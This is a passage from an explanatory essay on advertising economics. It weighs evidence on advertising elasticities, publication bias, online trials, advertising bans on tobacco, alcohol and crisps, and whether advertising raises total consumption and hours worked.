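The other main reason the early averages were too high is publication bias, the tendency of researchers and journals to report results that show an effect and not report the rest. Suppose the true elasticity is 0.01 and a study's estimate has a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of 0.05. By the usual standard, the estimate is significant only if it is about 0.10 or higher. If only significant results are published, every published study of this kind will report an elasticity at least ten times the true one.

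This bias leaves a trace, since imprecise studies will report larger effects than precise ones. Korkames, Stanley and Stremersch (2025), in *Meta-analysis of advertising effectiveness*, looked for it in 538 brand elasticities from 40 studies. The simple averages were 0.09 in the short term and 0.14 in the long term, close to earlier findings. They then fitted

reported elasticity = b₀ + b₁ × standard error

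where b₀ is the elasticity that a perfectly precise study would be expected to find. It came to 0.0008 in the short term and 0.03 in the long term, and neither differed significantly from zero. The slope b₁ was 1.90 for short-term estimates. If advertising had no effect at all and researchers reported only significant positive results, it would be about 2.34.

The 0.0008 figure is probably too low. Precise studies may differ from imprecise ones in other ways, such as the products they cover. A second method, which used only studies with enough data to detect an effect reliably, gave 0.02 in the short term and 0.05 in the long term. Korkames and colleagues also found that the elasticity depends on circumstances, and their preferred range is 0.003 to 0.10, with the highest values for favorable cases such as internet advertising for new entertainment products.

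| Evidence | Average elasticity | Extra sales from doubling advertising |
|---|---|---|
| Assmus and colleagues, short term | 0.22 | 16% |
| Sethuraman and colleagues, short term | 0.12 | 8.7% |
| Split-cable trials, 1982–1988 | 0.05 | 3.5% |
| Shapiro and colleagues, long term | 0.023 | 1.6% |
| Korkames and colleagues, short term | 0.0008 | 0.06% |
| Korkames and colleagues, long term | 0.03 | 2.1% |

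Shapiro and colleagues suggest that television advertising may also have become less effective since the 1980s. That may explain some of the fall, but Korkames and colleagues found no decline over time in the elasticities that individual studies report. Better methods therefore seem to account for most of the fall.

Reverse causation remains a problem even with detailed modern data. *Leveraging Large Scale Granular Single Source Data for TV Advertising* (2025) links television viewing to purchases, household by household, for customers of a large food-delivery platform. A simple analysis overstated the elasticities by 55% compared with one that used only differences in exposure unrelated to how much a household was likely to order.

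### Why trials with millions of people leave so much doubt

Websites can assign advertisements at random to millions of people, which seemed likely to solve these problems. *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2015) analyzed 25 such trials with large American retailers and brokerages, which spent $2.8 million on the campaigns. In the median trial, the 95% confidence interval for the return on investment, roughly the range of returns compatible with the data, was still more than 100 percentage points wide.

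Their 2013 draft uses a typical two-week campaign, costing 14 cents per person, to show why. Customers spend an average of $7 with the retailer over the two weeks, but because they buy rarely and then spend a lot, the standard deviation (a measure of how much individuals differ from the average) is $75. If half of each extra dollar of sales is gross profit, a campaign that raises sales by 35 cents per person, or 5%, earns 17.5 cents, a return of 25%. That is a very good campaign, but the trial has to detect a 35-cent increase in average spending when the standard deviation is $75.

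With N people in each group, the standard error of the difference between the groups is

standard error = $75 × √(2/N)

For a million people in each group, this comes to about 11 cents, and the confidence interval extends about 21 cents on either side of the estimate. Even if the estimate happened to be exactly right, the advertiser could say only that the campaign added between 14 and 56 cents per person. That range runs from losing half the campaign's cost to earning back twice its cost. Halving the interval would take four times as many people.

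Smaller trials are more likely to miss a real effect. With 200,000 people in total, the retailer would fail to detect any effect of this excellent campaign 74% of the time. The median retail trial would have had to be 61 times larger to reliably tell a 10% return from a 0% return. The median trial for the financial firms, whose customers either open a lucrative account or do nothing, would have had to be 1,241 times larger.

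Running a trial for another week improves precision only if that week's effect is at least about half the average of the weeks before. Otherwise, the extra data adds more noise than information. Researchers therefore tend to stop after one to four weeks, which leaves slow effects largely untested.

A trial that finds no effect is therefore only weak evidence that the advertising had none. That is no reason to trust the older regressions, which have the same noise and are also biased. In the typical campaign, advertising accounts for about five millionths of the variation in what people spend, so a regression that omits another influence even half that size will be badly wrong.

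Some campaigns fail by a wide enough margin to detect. In *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*, Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2015) ran trials at eBay, which paid search engines to show its links above the ordinary results. The advertisements on searches that included eBay's own name had no measurable short-term benefit. When eBay stopped paying for them, most of the people who would have clicked on the advertisement clicked on the free link to eBay instead.

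For other searches, eBay switched off its advertisements in randomly chosen regions. Lewis and Rao report that the advertising accounted for an estimated 0.44% of sales, with a confidence interval from −0.77% to 1.66%. This estimate implies a return of −68%, though even this very large trial could not rule out a 16% profit. Blake and colleagues found that the advertisements influenced new and infrequent customers, but that most of the money was spent on frequent customers who would have bought anyway. We would expect this if the advertisements worked mainly by informing people or reminding them that eBay exists.

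The eBay result also shows that an average can hide a large effect on a few people. An advertisement can have the same elasticity whether it makes one person in a thousand switch brands or makes everybody 0.1 percentage points more likely to switch, but it greatly changes what someone buys only in the first case.

### Diminishing returns

Economists usually expect each extra dollar of advertising to sell less than the one before. A constant elasticity below one implies this. With an elasticity of 0.12, raising a budget from $10 million to $20 million increases sales by 8.7%, but another 8.7% increase costs a further $20 million.

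There is less direct evidence of diminishing returns. Lodish's trials cast doubt on the common belief that more television advertising is better than less. In Shapiro and colleagues' data, the median return was −57% on a brand's whole advertising schedule and −88% on a single week, but this gap is partly due to their formula, which assumes diminishing returns. A more flexible curve gave similar elasticities. Trials can hardly measure how returns change with spending, because the effect of slightly increasing a budget is even smaller and the sales data are just as noisy.

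Shapiro and colleagues' formula also shows how much a low elasticity can understate the effect of advertising as a whole. The formula relates sales to the logarithm of one plus the stock of past advertising. For a brand with the median elasticity and the median amount of advertising, it implies that doubling the advertising would raise sales by 1%, while stopping it altogether would eventually reduce them by about 8%. The 8% figure is a rough extrapolation. After the corrections, the typical brand's advertising stock varied by only about 3% of its average, so the data contain little information about what happens when a brand stops advertising.

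### Why firms keep buying

Lewis and Rao roughly estimate that American advertisers as a group would break even only if advertising brought them $3,500 to $5,500 in extra sales per household each year. Firms may take some of these sales from each other. They keep spending on advertising even though it is an open question whether it brings in that much.

Shapiro and colleagues estimate that, at a 30% margin, 34% of brands earned more from their television advertising than it cost. They could be statistically confident of a profit for only 12% of brands, and of a loss for 30%. Some of the brands that didn't profit might do so if they advertised less.

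Rivalry explains less than the example of the two cigarette brands might suggest. The calculations for the 288 brands hold competitors' advertising fixed, so most brands would have gained by skipping a week even if their rivals had kept advertising. A leading rival's advertising significantly reduced a brand's sales in only about 10% of cases, and significantly increased them in another 10%.

Poor measurement is a more convincing explanation. If firms can't tell a good budget from a bad one, competition won't eliminate the bad ones, and similar firms may spend very different amounts. Lewis and Rao found that, within industries such as car rental and online brokerage, some companies spent more than five times as large a share of their revenue on advertising as otherwise similar companies. Managers who start from the inflated averages in the older literature may also dismiss a disappointing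 result as a fluke.

The people who could correct these mistakes often have little reason to. A manager may fear for their job if the advertising they oversaw proves unprofitable. An employee whose bonus depends on the reported return can leave out bad results or try different statistical methods until one gives a high number, and the boss will rarely have the data to object. Shapiro and colleagues say their conversations with managers support both explanations, mistaken beliefs and bad incentives, but they did not measure how much each contributes.

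## Does advertising enlarge demand for a whole kind of product?

The extra sales a brand gains from advertising may come from its rivals or from people who would otherwise not have bought that kind of product. Only the second source increases demand for the whole category. Category demand is better evidence about what people want than brand demand, because choosing crisps over fruit is a bigger change than choosing one brand of crisps over another.

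### Records of whole industries

Borden found that advertising mainly affects demand for particular brands. Bagwell reports that Borden attributed trends in demand for a whole category to social and environmental conditions, and thought advertising reinforced those trends. On this view, cigarette advertising could speed up a spread of smoking that had other causes. The idea is plausible but hard to test, because an industry that is growing for other reasons will also tend to advertise more.

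Jean-Jacques Lambin's 1976 study covered 107 brands from 16 types of product in eight Western European countries, mostly during the 1960s. Advertising raised a brand's own sales and lowered its rivals' sales, and rivals tended to respond by advertising more. These effects largely canceled out, and Lambin found only limited support for the idea that advertising increases demand for an industry's products. Most of the advertising he studied was therefore combative in Marshall's sense.

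Studies of single industries disagree. Bagwell lists studies that found a positive relationship between an industry's advertising and its sales for American oranges, American cars, and cigarettes in both Britain and the United States. But he also lists three that found no such effect for American cigarettes and one that found none for British instant coffee. Since the studies disagree even about cigarettes in the United States, differences in method probably explain much of the disagreement.

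The largest early study shows how much the method can matter. In 1974, William Comanor and Thomas Wilson examined about thirty American manufacturing industries and concluded that advertising affected industry demand far more than prices did. Grabowski identified a flaw in their data. The corporate tax records they used assigned all of a company's sales and advertising to its main line of business. If a soap maker bought a cosmetics company and cosmetics became its main business, recorded sales and advertising would both jump in cosmetics and drop in soap, even if no shopper had changed their habits. An earlier study of the same years, which used better sales figures, found a significant effect of advertising in only a handful of categories.

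Grabowski's own analysis covered 1956 to 1972. A simple regression showed significant effects in several categories, but once he allowed for the effect of sales on advertising and for competing advertising from other industries, they remained only in a few very heavily advertised categories. An educational foundation of the American advertising agencies' association paid for part of this work. The agencies had reason to welcome the result because it helped clear them of Galbraith's charge.

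### What the advertising industry found

The Institute of Practitioners in Advertising, the professional body for British agencies, gives awards to campaigns that can show results. Angear's *Does advertising grow markets?* reviewed the cases from 1980 to 2022. Of 598 cases about a single brand, 74 (12%) reported growth in the whole market. Angear attributes the low share to substitution, since someone who tries a new brand of jam will probably eat less of their usual one.

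Whether a market has grown also depends on how broadly it is defined. Sensodyne enlarged the market for toothpaste for sensitive teeth by taking sales from regular toothpaste. Aldi and Lidl enlarged the discount supermarket sector mostly by taking sales from traditional supermarkets. The broader the category, the less likely a campaign is to have enlarged it.

The advertising industry has an interest in this conclusion, and Angear wrote for the Advertising Association, a British trade body. An earlier essay in the association's series uses the same evidence to question bans on advertising junk food, and suggests that smaller portions might do more to keep people's weight down. But the conclusion is unflattering to people who sell advertising, and many of them don't believe it. In a 2016 poll of advertising planners, two thirds agreed that most successful advertising grows markets.

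The count is weak evidence whatever the motive behind it. Agencies write the award entries and choose which results to include. They would presumably want to mention market growth if they noticed it, but they could easily miss it. If a brand with 5% of a market increases its sales by a tenth, entirely from people new to the market, the market grows by only 0.5%. The earlier essay also acknowledges that the review did not examine whether all the advertising in a market combined enlarges it.

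### Why a firm gains little from enlarging a category it shares

Most advertisers have little reason to try to enlarge demand for a whole kind of product. Suppose a firm keeps 30% of each extra dollar of sales as gross profit and spends $1 million on a campaign. If the campaign takes sales from rivals, it has to bring in about $3.3 million in sales to pay for itself. If it instead attracts new customers to the category, and they choose among brands in the same proportions as existing customers, a firm with a tenth of the market gets only a tenth of the new sales. The category would have to grow by about $33 million for that firm to break even, but by only about $4.2 million for a firm with 80% of the market.

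This may explain why many of the exceptions in Angear's review are dominant brands, such as Cadbury in chocolate and Gordon's in gin. It may also explain the result for oranges. One grower's fruit is much like another's, so a single grower would gain almost nothing from persuading people to eat more oranges, but growers can share the cost through their organizations. Most markets have neither a dominant firm nor a joint campaign. Category effects are scarce in those markets partly because firms have rarely tried to produce them, so their scarcity is weak evidence of what advertising could do if someone had a strong reason to enlarge the whole category.

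Some firms enlarge the category anyway, as a side effect of promoting their own products. Prescription drugs are the clearest case. Dubois, Griffith and O'Connell (2016), in *The effects of banning advertising in junk food markets*, summarize a study of American antidepressants by Bradley Shapiro. He compared neighboring areas in different television markets, as he later did in the study of 288 brands, and found that advertisements for particular antidepressants strongly expanded the whole market. An advertisement may prompt someone to see a doctor about their depression, but the doctor decides what to prescribe and may well choose a competitor's drug.

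Not all drug advertising has this effect. Other researchers found that television advertising did not expand the market for statins, which lower cholesterol, although it did expand the market for yogurt. Comparative drug advertising, which criticizes a rival's product, took sales from rivals but reduced total demand, presumably because some people who saw companies criticize each other's drugs decided against taking any of them.

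### Tobacco and alcohol bans

An advertising ban is a more direct test of how all the advertising in a category affects demand. Governments began restricting tobacco advertising in the 1960s, and researchers have debated the results ever since. *Advertising bans as a means of tobacco control policy* (Quentin, Neubauer and colleagues, 2007) reviewed 24 studies that tracked total tobacco consumption over time. Eighteen found that bans reduced consumption, but only ten of these results were statistically significant.

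Fifteen of the studies concerned the American ban on television and radio advertising of cigarettes, which began in 1971. The ban was a poor test of advertising's effect on demand because manufacturers moved much of their money into print, and by one account their total advertising spending rose by 200% over the following decade. The ban also removed regular anti-smoking messages, which broadcasters had been required to carry at a rate of one for every few cigarette commercials.

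Saffer (2003), in *The Effect of Advertising on Tobacco and Alcohol Consumption*, explains why partial bans might do little even when comprehensive ones work. His explanation rests on diminishing returns. For illustration, suppose that cigarette advertising raises smoking by

8 × A ÷ (A + 1) percent

where A is the amount of advertising. If A is 4, smoking is 6.4% higher than it would be without any advertising. Halving A to 2 still leaves it 5.3% higher, so half of the advertising accounts for only about one percentage point. Removing the other half eliminates the remaining 5.3 points. And if manufacturers respond to a television ban by buying more magazine pages and billboards, advertising may not fall by anything like half.

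The same reasoning could explain why many studies of national advertising budgets find no effect. Tobacco and alcohol companies spent about 6 to 9% of their revenue on advertising, compared with around 3% for the average American firm. At that level, increasing or decreasing advertising by a few percent might hardly change demand, even if advertising as a whole affected it a good deal. Saffer notes that studies of local advertising, which varies more, generally do find an effect.

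*Tobacco Advertising* (Saffer and Chaloupka, 1999), a study of 22 wealthy countries, estimated that comprehensive advertising bans reduce tobacco consumption by 6.3%, while limited bans have little or no effect. A 10% price increase in high-income countries reduces consumption by about 4%, so a comprehensive ban would have about the same effect as a 16% price increase.

Jon Nelson disputes this kind of finding on three grounds in *Cigarette Demand, Structural Change, and Advertising Bans*. Countries may adopt bans because smoking is already declining and smokers have lost political influence, in which case the decline causes the ban. The relationship between smoking and its causes also changed around 1985, so a single equation for the whole period is misleading. Finally, cigarette consumption drifts up or down for decades instead of returning to a stable level, and two things that drift this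 way can easily appear related when they are not. Nelson therefore studied yearly growth rates of cigarette consumption in 20 countries from 1970 to 1995, and found that bans had no effect, however strict.

Nelson's objections are serious, but his method may miss a slow effect. If a ban works mainly by discouraging teenagers from starting to smoke, total consumption would fall only slightly each year, as older smokers die or quit and fewer new ones replace them. Yearly growth rates are noisy, so that change would be hard to detect.

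Counting published results does not settle whether advertising bans reduce demand. Lancaster and Lancaster collected 199 published estimates of the effect of bans and concluded that bans have little or no effect, since 70.8% of the estimates were not significantly negative. But the other 29.2% were, and if bans had no effect, the usual statistical test would produce a significantly negative result only about 2.5% of the time. Publication bias could account for some of this excess. Quentin and colleagues add that the count gives more weight to studies that report many estimates and includes some estimates that the original researchers had rejected. *The Effect of Cigarette Advertising Bans on Consumption* (2008), a formal meta-analysis, also found no significant effect.

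The most recent meta-analysis, *Effectiveness of tobacco advertising, promotion and sponsorship bans on smoking prevalence* (Saad, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), reaches a different conclusion. It combined 16 studies and found that the odds of being a smoker were 20% lower under a ban, with a confidence interval from 5% to 32%. Odds are the number of smokers divided by the number of nonsmokers, so in a country where 25% of people smoke, 20% lower odds would mean that about 21% do. People were also 37% less likely to start smoking under a ban, but no more likely to quit.

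There are good reasons to doubt that bans caused all of this difference. BMJ Group, which publishes the journal, notes that most of the studies were observational and had no direct comparison group, and that all of those it counts had a moderate or high risk of bias. Their results also varied enormously. Most of the studies assessed only partial bans, which Saffer and Chaloupka found to have little or no effect. Either their finding is wrong or, more likely, the new estimate includes the effects of taxes, warnings and changing attitudes that accompanied the bans. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, which has its own interest in the question, presents these figures as results for comprehensive bans in its fact sheet *Comprehensive Bans on Tobacco Advertising, Promotion, and Sponsorship Effectively Decreases Tobacco Use* (2026).

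*A systematic review and network meta-analysis of population-level interventions* (Akter, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) compared tobacco policies using a method that can rank them even when no study has tested them side by side. Smoking bans in places such as workplaces reduced the odds of smoking by 19%, anti-smoking campaigns by 15%, and tax increases by 12%. The review does not rank advertising bans and discusses them only as one of several "miscellaneous policies", so Saad and colleagues' 20% does not show that advertising bans work better than taxes.

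Anti-smoking campaigns are also advertising, and they appear to reduce demand for cigarettes as a whole. They have some advantages over commercial advertising, since the sponsor doesn't care which brand loses sales and often has alarming facts to report. However, they often accompany other policies, which makes their own effect hard to isolate, and Akter and colleagues found signs of publication bias in the research on whether they help people quit.

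The evidence on alcohol is thinner. Saffer found that alcohol consumption was about 16% lower in countries that banned advertising for spirits than in countries with no bans, and about 11% lower again in countries that also banned advertising for beer and wine. These comparisons are weak evidence that bans reduce drinking, because countries where people disapprove of drinking may both drink less and restrict advertising. *Alcohol Consumption and Alcohol Advertising Bans* (Saffer, 2000) accounted for the effect of drinking on legislation and estimated that one more ban could reduce consumption by 5 to 8%. It also estimated that a 10% price increase reduces drinking by only about 2%. One more ban would then have the same effect as a price increase of 25 to 40%, which seems large.

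### A simulated ban on crisp advertising

Dubois and colleagues studied British crisps (potato chips), a product people already know about without advertising. They linked people's purchase records to their television viewing, and compared people of similar age, family type and income who had seen different amounts of crisp advertising. They then used the results to simulate a ban on advertising crisps.

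The first step was to estimate how each brand's advertising affects demand. If Walkers, the market leader, stopped advertising its regular crisps for a month, their sales would fall by 1.6%. Sales of Pringles would rise by 0.24%, but sales of Golden Wonder, another rival, would fall by 1.05%. Total demand for crisps would fall by 0.43%. Walkers' advertising thus takes customers from Pringles but brings customers to Golden Wonder. It also encourages people to buy larger packs.

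The next step was to remove all crisp advertising, including the lingering effect of past advertisements, while keeping prices the same. The quantity of crisps sold fell by 15%, mainly because people bought them less often.

However, firms would change their prices after a ban. Advertising makes people less sensitive to the price of crisps, so without it a high price would lose a firm more customers. When Dubois and colleagues let firms choose new prices, the average price fell by 4%, and Walkers cut the price of its medium-sized pack from £1.26 to £1.11. The lower prices recovered about a third of the lost sales, so sales fell by just under 10% in total.

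The simulation also shows what people would choose instead. The table gives the share of shopping occasions on which people chose each type of food.

| | Before the ban | Ban, same prices | Ban, new prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisps | 35.3% | 30.1% | 31.3% |
| Other junk food | 38.9% | 42.4% | 41.6% |
| Healthier food | 25.7% | 27.5% | 27.1% |

About two thirds of the people who gave up crisps on a given occasion switched to chocolate, cakes and other junk food, which was on average less healthy than the crisps. After the price cuts, people chose crisps on 11% fewer occasions than before, but chose junk food of any kind on only about 2% fewer. So advertising seems to have increased demand for crisps substantially, but demand for junk food as a whole very little. A ban covering all junk food might reduce that demand more, because other snacks would lose their advertising too.

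The 15% figure depends heavily on the model, because no ban took place and the researchers had to extrapolate from ordinary differences in advertising to none at all. People who watch an unusual amount of television may also eat more crisps while watching, whether or not they see an advertisement for them. Dubois and colleagues got similar results from a check based on the price of advertising time, but that check also depended on what each person watched.

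The direction of the price change may differ between products. Tremblay and Tremblay argue in *Re-interpreting the effect of an advertising ban on cigarette smoking* that a cigarette advertising ban weakens competition and so raises prices. If so, smoking may fall after a ban partly because cigarettes cost more, and the fall would overstate how much the advertising had made people want to smoke.

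### Food advertising restrictions in practice

Several governments have restricted food advertising. In 2016 Chile limited the marketing of unhealthy food to children, put warning labels on packages and banned the sale of such food in schools. Lindsey Smith Taillie and colleagues reported in 2020 that purchases of the sugary drinks covered by the law fell by about 24% compared with the earlier trend. The measures all began together, so the study cannot separate the effect of the marketing limits from that of the others.

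London is a cleaner test because its transport authority restricted advertising and nothing else. In 2019 it removed advertisements for food and drink high in fat, salt or sugar from the city's buses, trains and stations. Amy Yau and colleagues reported in 2022 that London households bought 6.7% fewer calories from these products than expected without the policy, based on earlier trends and on households in the north of England. This is a surprisingly large effect for a ban that didn't cover television or the internet. Other differences between London and the north may explain some of it, and the confidence interval runs from about 3% to 10%.

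The United Kingdom went further in January 2026, when it banned paid online advertising for less healthy food and limited television advertising for it to after 9 p.m. Companies can still advertise a brand if they do not show an identifiable less healthy product, and they can still use posters. By Saffer's reasoning, these exceptions could greatly weaken the policy. The rules have been in force for less than a year, too short a time to judge their effect on eating habits.

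### New wants or new knowledge?

Together, the better studies suggest that all the advertising for an established kind of product raises demand for it by between zero and about 10%. This estimate is rough because its upper end comes from a simulation and from advertising bans that often coincided with other policies.

Advertising seems most likely to enlarge demand for a whole kind of product when many potential customers know little about it or have not yet tried it. Carex, a brand of liquid soap, expanded its market by persuading people who did not wash their hands to start. Antidepressants are another example, since some people with depression may not know that drugs can treat it. In these cases, advertising may have taught people how to get something they already wanted, such as avoiding illness or feeling better. But an advertisement can also persuade people that ordinary sadness is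 an illness, and sales figures do not show whether patients have learned something or been misled.

Tobacco is habit-forming, and its advertising can reach people who don't yet smoke. Saad and colleagues found that advertising bans affect whether people start smoking but not whether they quit, although only four studies measured starting and three measured quitting. This is what we would expect if advertising helps to recruit smokers and nicotine keeps them smoking. Advertising would then be partly responsible for a lasting craving even if it only helped prompt the first cigarette, and a small effect on starting could add up over decades.

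Instant coffee is habit-forming too, but the British study found no category effect, perhaps because most people who might like it had already tried it. Crisps are harder to explain because they were already familiar. Dubois and colleagues reproduce one advertisement that shows the former footballer Gary Lineker with the FA Cup full of Walkers crisps, which conveys no useful information about crisps. The advertisement may only remind people of a snack they already like, or it may make them like crisps more. The researchers' model fits both explanations equally well. If advertising distorts people's choices, the simulated ban benefits consumers by about £19 million a month, but if advertising makes people enjoy crisps more, the ban costs them about £20 million.

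## Does advertising raise total consumption?

In the simulated ban on crisp advertising, most of the people who gave up crisps chose another snack. If people usually substitute in this way, advertising could enlarge some categories at the expense of others without changing total consumption. Advertising can raise total household spending only if it leads people to save less, borrow more or earn more, and for most people earning more means working longer.

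Researchers have mostly used national statistics to study whether advertising raises total consumption, because a trial would have to remove all advertising from some people's lives for years. In the quarterly American data that Molinari and Turino compiled for 1976 to 2006, advertising and consumption had a correlation of 0.66. But many firms set their advertising budgets as a percentage of sales, so this correlation could appear even if advertising had no effect on total spending.

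### Early estimates

In 1972 Lester Taylor and Daniel Weiserbs concluded from annual American data that advertising raises total consumption. They estimated that an extra dollar of advertising per person increased consumption by $4.55 in the short run and $7.85 in the long run (reported in Marattin 2003, *An Econometric Analysis of Aggregate Demand in Italy from 1980 to 2000*). Two British studies put the long-run effect of an extra pound at £4.48 and £8.97, but a third found no relationship. For Italy, Marattin estimated that a 1% increase in advertising raised total consumption by 0.034% in the short run and 0.16% in the long run.

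These effects are suspiciously large. American advertising spending is about 3% of consumer spending, so Taylor and Weiserbs's figures correspond to elasticities of roughly 0.14 and 0.24. Shapiro and colleagues studied 288 brands and found that the average elasticity of a brand's sales with respect to its own advertising was only 0.023, including any sales it took from rivals. Total consumption could respond ten times as strongly only if each brand's advertising helped other firms far more than it helped the brand itself. But in the same study, a leading rival's advertising reduced a brand's sales about as often as it increased them.

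A likelier explanation is that the early estimates include some of the effect of consumption on advertising. Taylor and Weiserbs tried to correct for this but acknowledged they could not rule it out.

### Which comes first?

In a 1972 book, Richard Schmalensee used timing to investigate whether advertising drives consumption or consumption drives advertising. He took standard equations for consumption and added advertising from either the previous, current or next quarter. The next quarter's advertising fitted best. People can't respond to advertisements that haven't yet appeared, so he concluded that consumption drives advertising. However, he didn't test whether chance could explain the differences in fit, and the pattern doesn't rule out that each affects the other.

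He returned to the question with two colleagues in Ashley, Granger and Schmalensee's *Advertising and Aggregate Consumption* (1980), which used a test that Clive Granger had devised. One series "Granger-causes" another if its past values improve forecasts of the other. Advertising (A) Granger-causes consumption (C) if

MSE(C, A) < MSE(C)

where MSE(C) is the mean squared error of the best forecast from past consumption alone, and MSE(C, A) is the error when the forecast also uses past advertising.

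Ashley and colleagues built their forecasting models on quarterly data from 1956 to 1970 and tested them on data from 1971 to 1975, so that a model could not succeed just by fitting chance patterns in the data used to build it. Using past consumption reduced the error in forecasting advertising by 26%, an improvement that chance would produce up to 9% of the time. Using past advertising reduced the error in forecasting consumption by only 5%, which could easily be due to chance. They found some evidence that consumption drives advertising, but none that advertising drives consumption.

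But the test could easily have missed a real effect. Forecasts were typically off by about 1.5% for spending on consumer goods and 2.5% for advertising. If the elasticity of consumption with respect to advertising is 0.02, an unexpected 2.5% rise in advertising increases consumption by 0.05%, far too little to notice. Even with an elasticity of 0.14, the increase would be 0.35%, and predicting it perfectly would reduce the mean squared error of the consumption forecasts by only about 5%. Twenty quarters are too few to detect such a small improvement reliably.

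Granger causality has other limits, because it concerns prediction rather than causation in the ordinary sense:

- It says nothing about effects within the same quarter. After Ashley and colleagues removed the predictable part of each series, advertising and consumption still had a correlation of 0.50 within a quarter, and the test could not show which was driving the other.
- It can miss slow effects. Ashley and colleagues acknowledged that their method was poorly suited to detecting cultural change. If decades of advertising had gradually made Americans keener on buying things, quarterly forecasts might look no different.
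- It can suggest an effect where none exists. If firms advertise more because they correctly expect a boom, advertising will help to predict consumption even if nobody responds to it.

Ernst Berndt also objected that Ashley and colleagues used raw data for consumption but seasonally adjusted data for advertising. Seasonal adjustment removes regular patterns such as the rush before Christmas. The standard procedure calculates each quarter's adjusted figure partly from later quarters, so the figure contains information about the future, which is a serious flaw in a test that depends on timing. Ashley and colleagues had recognized the problem, but they expected it to make advertising look more like a cause of consumption. If they were right, the adjustment cannot explain why they found no effect of advertising on consumption.

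Jung and Seldon, in *The macroeconomic relationship between advertising and consumption* (1995), returned to the American data with newer methods. They tested whether advertising and consumption are cointegrated, meaning that both drift over time but keep a stable long-run relationship. When cointegrated series move apart, researchers can observe which one adjusts to restore the relationship. Marattin reports that Jung and Seldon found that advertising and consumption each influence the other.

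More recent work again favors a one-way effect, from GDP to advertising. Hu and Sanyal's *Advertisement Spending and Income* (2016) applied similar methods to American data from 1900 to 2007. When advertising departed from its usual relationship with GDP, it closed about a third of the gap the following year, while GDP hardly adjusted. However, GDP includes much more than household spending, and annual data may hide the order of events. Ashley and colleagues cite evidence that sales respond to advertising almost entirely within a year, and that advertising responds to sales mostly within a year.

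Together, these studies make it fairly clear that consumption affects advertising. They don't rule out that advertising also affects consumption, because an effect of realistic size would be nearly impossible to detect in national statistics.

### A model economy without advertising

Molinari and Turino instead built a mathematical model of the American economy, estimated it from quarterly data, and calculated how the economy would differ if nobody advertised.

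In the model, each firm's advertising adds to its goodwill, which fades by about 16% a quarter, halving in just under a year. Goodwill makes households feel that they have too little of the firm's product. The parameter γ (gamma) measures how strongly rivals' goodwill reduces demand for that product. If γ is 0, rivals' advertising doesn't reduce it at all, so all advertising enlarges the market. If γ is 1, advertising is purely combative, and the effects cancel out when all firms advertise equally.

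Leaving aside habits and economic growth, a household's satisfaction from consumption depends on

C − (1 − γ) × S

where C is what it consumes and S is the dissatisfaction that advertising would create if none of it canceled out. Suppose C is 100 and S is 10. If γ is 1, the household feels as well off as it would without advertising. If γ is 0, consuming 100 feels like consuming only 90.

Molinari and Turino estimated γ at 0.593, with a 90% interval from 0.354 to 0.822. At that value, the 100 in the example would feel like about 96. The table compares the economy with advertising to the same economy without it, with 90% intervals in brackets.

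| | Estimated model (γ = 0.593) | Purely combative advertising (γ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Consumption | +6.79% (0.42 to 17.3) | −1.56% (−2.77 to −0.37) |
| Hours worked | +11.0% (1.58 to 25.3) | +0.99% (0.25 to 1.81) |
| Hourly wage | −2.47% (−6.28 to −0.25) | no change |
| GDP | +6.43% (0.47 to 16.9) | −1.55% (−2.73 to −0.33) |

The increase in consumption comes from what economists call the work-and-spend channel. When people feel they have too little, they value an extra purchase more relative to an extra hour of leisure, so they offer to work longer. Wages fall a little, firms hire more labor and produce more, and households spend the additional income. This is close to Galbraith's picture of an economy that creates the wants it then satisfies.

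If γ is 1, advertising doesn't change people's willingness to work. It still employs people who could otherwise make goods, so consumption falls. Interpolating between the two columns suggests that advertising stops raising consumption when γ reaches about 0.9.

When advertising becomes more productive in the model, people spend more in the short run, mainly by saving less, so investment falls and total output hardly changes. Molinari and Turino estimate that advertising made American consumption 22.5% more volatile and investment 13.4% less volatile.

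The model also implies that advertising makes households worse off, whether their welfare is judged by the tastes they would have without advertising or the tastes they have with it. The long-run loss is equivalent to 5.32% of consumption by the first standard and 1.22% by the second. People work 7% more than they would in a perfectly competitive economy but consume only 2% more.

### How much does the model prove?

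Molinari and Turino's main evidence that advertising enlarges demand is that their 90% interval for γ excludes 1, the value for purely combative advertising. But their method combines the data with a prior, a starting assumption about which values are likely. They assumed that every value from 0 to 1 was equally likely, so the 90% interval ran from 0.05 to 0.95 and excluded 1 before they looked at any data. The real evidence against purely combative advertising is that the data narrowed the interval by about half and lowered its upper end to 0.82.

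The strength of this evidence depends on whether the model correctly explains why advertising and consumption move together from quarter to quarter. The model includes five kinds of shock to the economy: changes in productivity, people's willingness to work, government spending, investment and the productivity of advertising. It has no separate shock for households wanting to spend more now and save less. If shoppers grew more confident and firms advertised more in response, the model could wrongly count the extra spending as an effect of advertising. In the model, advertising shocks account for 16.9% of the short-run variation in consumption, which seems a lot for an industry that makes up about 2% of the economy.

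Molinari and Turino also partly assumed how strongly advertising affects tastes. They set θ (theta), the parameter that controls this effect, rather than estimating it. They chose a value that makes firms in the model spend 2.9% of GDP on advertising, which they considered consistent with the data. These firms advertise only as long as the last dollar pays for itself, so heavy spending implies that advertising has a strong effect on tastes. If real firms advertise too much, as Shapiro and colleagues' results suggest, this method overstates that effect.

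Most importantly, the model assumes that advertising works by making people want more goods and leaves out informative advertising, so the data can't show which account is right. They can only help determine how much of the assumed effect cancels out between firms.

A rough calculation based on actual brands gives a smaller effect. Shapiro and colleagues' formula implies that a typical brand would eventually lose about 8% of its sales if it alone stopped advertising. If 59% of that effect cancels out when all firms advertise, as Molinari and Turino's estimate suggests, advertising as a whole raises demand by about 3%. This is probably too high for total consumption, because the 288 brands were among the best-selling in the country and households also spend a lot on things that are advertised little, such as rent. Advertising may therefore raise total consumption by 1% or 2%, but the evidence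 is also compatible with no effect.

### Does advertising make people work more?

If the work-and-spend channel is real, people should work longer when they see more advertising. John Brack and Keith Cowling tested this in 1983 with data on American manufacturing from 1919 to 1976. They estimated that the work year in 1976 was 27% longer than it would have been if advertising had not grown. Cowling and Poolsombat explain in *Advertising And Labour Supply* that this figure comes from multiplying an elasticity of 0.18 by a 150% increase in advertising per person. That method is accurate only for small changes. With a constant elasticity, the increase would be about 18%.

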